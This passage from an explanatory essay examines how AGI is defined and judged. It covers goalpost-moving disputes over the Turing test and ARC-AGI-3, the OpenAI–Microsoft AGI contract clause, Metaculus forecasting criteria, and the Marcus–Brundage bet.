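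The history of temperature shows that the first question cannot be decisive. Daniell objected to Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of silver after Wedgwood had produced it, and he was right. His objection was fair because he had evidence besides his disbelief. An early warning can also be too vague to be useful. Someone who says in advance that no test can prove AGI can dismiss every pass, so a critic should say what combination of results would be enough.

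The third question applies only to claims about human-level AI. A test that nearly all people fail may be a good test of superhuman ability, but failing it cannot show that a machine is less generally intelligent than people.

For the Turing test, the answers mostly favour the critics. Jones and Bergen cite objections from 1964 and 1995 that human judges are too easily fooled. Chollet had proposed measuring the efficiency of learning six years before GPT-4.5 passed, and people find his original puzzles easy. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" only after the pass, but its complaint that the traditional test cannot reliably detect AGI was already old. Jones and Bergen's data also support it, because changing the persona made such a difference.

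Some individuals may still have changed their standard because a machine met it. An example would be someone who said for years that a machine would be intelligent if it passed the Turing test, then changed their mind in 2025 without giving a reason. This criticism doesn't apply to a philosopher who had always rejected the test. The field as a whole can seem to keep changing its mind just because different critics speak up after each success.

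ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent and closer case. ARC Prize stated the test's limits at launch and has kept the same definition of AGI. It also admitted that its prediction about efficiency was wrong, which suggests it was not refusing to accept the result. It had planned further versions before Astra's success.

It is less certain what those versions will measure. ARC Prize is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. People can get better at learning, but they cannot redesign their brains, and few make important innovations. If the next test requires either ability at a level beyond that of ordinary people, it will no longer be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the accusation of moving the goalposts will be justified.

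The third question is also relevant to the harness dispute. Nobody has tested people who lose all their reasoning between moves except what they write in their notes. Until somebody does, Astra's 62.7 per cent is useful for comparing models but does not show that Astra performs worse than people.

Forrester, a consultancy, makes the accusation against Marcus. He helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus had published those tasks well before Astra existed, so he did not invent them to avoid accepting the result. But Forrester objects that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. If most people would fail them, they set too high a standard for human-level general intelligence.

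People can also make the standard for AGI easier to meet. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines to keep them apart, whereas leading AI companies now try to remove it. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Brockman said "we're there", he offered no evidence that Astra met this requirement. It scored 99.9 per cent on a set of games and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, one of the benchmarks of professional work in OpenAI's announcement, but neither score shows that Astra met it.

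## Who decides when a contract, a bet or a forecast depends on AGI?

Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we're there" had no legal effect. A year earlier, under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Bets and forecasts about AGI also need a yes-or-no answer. The people who write them cannot wait for researchers to agree on a definition, so they have to choose criteria and name somebody to apply them.

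### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Behind that phrase was a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' later statements.

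OpenAI's only public definition of AGI was in its charter, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work but gives no way to measure this. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI had therefore written the definition, would apply it, and could use the result to get out of its obligations. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

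In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a more exact criterion. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

That figure came from OpenAI's obligations to its investors, not from any theory of intelligence. If the investors had been entitled to half as much, the threshold for the same machine would have been $50 billion. The forgetful contract-drafting model described earlier would have qualified if it could earn enough, and a system that could learn anything might have failed if competitors sold something similar at cost. The criterion was also less exact than it sounds, because the reported wording refers to the *ability to generate* profits. Accountants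 can check profits, but somebody would have had to judge a forecast of them.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) set out what would depend on AGI and what would not:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
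- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any models that came after AGI.

The dates in the last two terms limited how much either company could lose in a dispute over the meaning of AGI. With the panel, OpenAI would no longer be the sole judge of its own claim, though it would still choose when to make one. The companies did not publish the panel's membership or the definition it would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the "contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, but again did not give it.

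Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the agreement. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Microsoft's announcement (2026) does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this.

Siegler reports that when Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" at a briefing that September, someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. If he had said yes under the October 2025 terms, the claim would have gone to the panel and might have ended the revenue share. Under the new terms, his answer did not affect the payments.

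A date is much easier to enforce than a clause about AGI, because nobody can dispute whether it has passed. But the original clause would have kept an exceptionally powerful technology out of an ordinary commercial licence whenever it arrived, whereas a licence that runs through 2032 covers whatever OpenAI builds before then, however powerful.

### How forecasters write the question

Forecasting sites ask people to estimate when something will happen and later score their answers. Each question therefore needs resolution criteria, the conditions under which the site will settle it.

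A forecast of AGI is hard to score if it doesn't define the term. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report* with nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in a Korean article, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), that the prediction has no definition. The omission is surprising because Benaich scores his own forecasts every year. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and he requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them.

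Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, which defined AGI before giving a date. Its definition requires a system to outperform experts in the top 10 per cent on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050.

Forecasts on the site Metaculus point to a much earlier date. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has been collecting forecasts since January 2020. By the middle of 2026 about 1,800 people had taken part, and Metaculus gave their median as 3 September 2027. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, but the different definitions probably explain much of the 23-year gap. Metaculus asks for a single, unified system that meets four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

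| Condition | Evidence by late 2026 | Remaining room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, reliably, the kind of Turing test set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 | Whether short chats with inexperienced interrogators are strict enough |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Leading models since GPT-5 very probably exceed this | Very little |
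| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American admissions test, from images of the pages | GPT-4 reached this level, by one count | The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all the secret ARC-AGI-3 games | Those games do not require fast reactions, and none of them is *Montezuma's Revenge* |

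The Winograd challenge tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", but means the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small".

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted the first three conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT, but the question requires a single system to meet every condition. GPT-3 is also a doubtful example, since the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks implies that even GPT-4 would score only about 83 per cent on WinoGrande, a harder version of the Winograd challenge.

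Newer models can surely do better on the written tests, but a strict judge could still reject their results. A model trained on much of the web has probably read more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders cannot check. Enforcing the ten-exam limit may lead Metaculus to disqualify the most capable systems because of what they have read, but ignoring it would leave the condition with no guard against memorised answers.

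The Turing condition refers to the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that was last held in 2019 and whose silver medal nobody ever won. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "Ambiguous". The AGI question can still be resolved because it asks only for a test of that type, but somebody has to decide which tests qualify. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing condition the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. For instance, a judge could ask for something that developers train their models to refuse. Three years later, Mollick considered the condition already met.

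An earlier set of forecasts, from 1,645 people, had a median of 7 February 2027. The median has since moved about seven months later, while AI has improved. Forecasters may be allowing for the chance that nobody will run the remaining tests on a single system. One of those tests is playing a game from 1984, and a company gains little from proving that its latest model can do so.

The question's title now refers to "weakly general AI", but its web address still contains the words "artificial general intelligence". Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", which requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the stricter question's criteria, Metaculus's administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

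Even this version may be too easy. Traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is too weak at 76 per cent. The market's creator will decide whether the system that meets Metaculus' criteria is general enough to "feel comfortable calling it AGI", so the traders are forecasting how one person will use the word.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

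At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, drew ten tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays, which had proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. In shortened form, an AI has to:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
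2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including what the text only implies
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
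7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. But on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early forecast by 54 people gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

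The deadline is still a year away, so any count made in December 2026 is an estimate. The evidence is strongest for proofs and games. Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof that another OpenAI model had found, and ARC Prize found that Astra could learn unfamiliar games. A judge could still object that commercial video games are larger and faster than ARC's coloured grids.

The tasks involving films, novels, biographies and legal briefs don't specify how reliably a model must succeed. A model that writes one brief without inventing a case has shown it can, but a lawyer would want to know about the next hundred. The coding task is stricter because it requires reliably bug-free work, a standard few human programmers could meet over 10,000 lines. Kan and colleagues' November verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at software engineering suggests that no model has yet completed this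 task.

For the three prize-level tasks, the judges will have to rely on taste. The Navier–Stokes proof solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so it could well count as work of the highest rank. But the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, whether this one changed a paradigm, and how much people helped.

These three tasks may settle the bet. An AI that did all the others would have completed only seven, one short of the threshold, so Brundage needs a success on at least one of the three. Forrester's complaint that several tasks look like tests of superintelligence therefore matters to the result. Marcus could still win even if a machine could do everything that most people can do at a desk. His victory would show that AI had completed too few tasks on a list that combines ordinary human abilities with exceptional ones, but not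 that AGI had failed to arrive.

The bet is also unclear about whether different systems may complete different tasks, because its main condition refers to "AI systems" in the plural. In a separate forecast, which *2025 in AI predictions* quotes, Marcus wrote that "no single system" would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. If the judges count tasks across several systems, they will combine achievements in the way the AGI Society warned against.

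A narrower bet can be easier to settle because no one has to decide what general intelligence is. In 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, a question that takes expertise to judge. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### Stipulating AGI for a purpose

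The clause, the forecasting question and the bet solved different parts of the problem:

| | OpenAI–Microsoft clause | Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance? | No. The companies changed the criterion and the judge, then apparently dropped the clause | Mostly, but parts of the conditions need interpretation | The tasks, threshold and deadline are, but "Pulitzer-calibre" is a matter of opinion |
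| Who decides? | First OpenAI's board, later an expert panel once OpenAI made a declaration | Metaculus | A panel of judges |
| Open to gaming? | Very. OpenAI could time its declaration to suit itself | Somewhat. A developer could train a model for the Atari game | Less so, because the tasks are varied, though developers could train for some of them |
| Still close to what people mean by AGI? | Hardly, in the $100 billion version | Not very. The title now refers only to "weakly general" AI | Partly, but some tasks demand much more than ordinary human ability |

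People can stipulate a meaning for a limited purpose. An insurer may define a storm as wind above 55 miles an hour without settling any question in meteorology. A customer whose roof blows off at 54 isn't covered, but both sides knew the rule. The definition works because wind speed is easy to measure and closely related to the damage the customer wants to insure against.

The $100 billion threshold served one purpose because it was directly related to what the investors were owed. But the companies could have done the same by writing "until profits reach $100 billion" and leaving out AGI. They came close to this in April 2026, when they adopted dates and a cap on payments. Some forecasters have also stopped using the term. Lee notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. This is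 the kind of specific event that Toner recommends naming.

Contracts and forecasting websites can set workable criteria for AGI, but this gives only limited support to the idea that AGI needs no general definition. People object that $100 billion is a poor measure of AGI and that Metaculus's question is too weak. They couldn't object if "AGI" meant whatever a contract or a website stipulated. They do so because they already have a rough idea of a machine with broad abilities, and they can see that a machine without those abilities might meet the criterion. People can recognise a bad criterion using this rough idea, although it may be too vague to help them write a good one.

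A stipulation also binds only the people who accept it. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace theirs whenever both agreed, and Marcus and Brundage can settle their bet even if every other researcher rejects the ten tasks. Neither agreement gives outsiders a reason to call a machine that meets its terms AGI.
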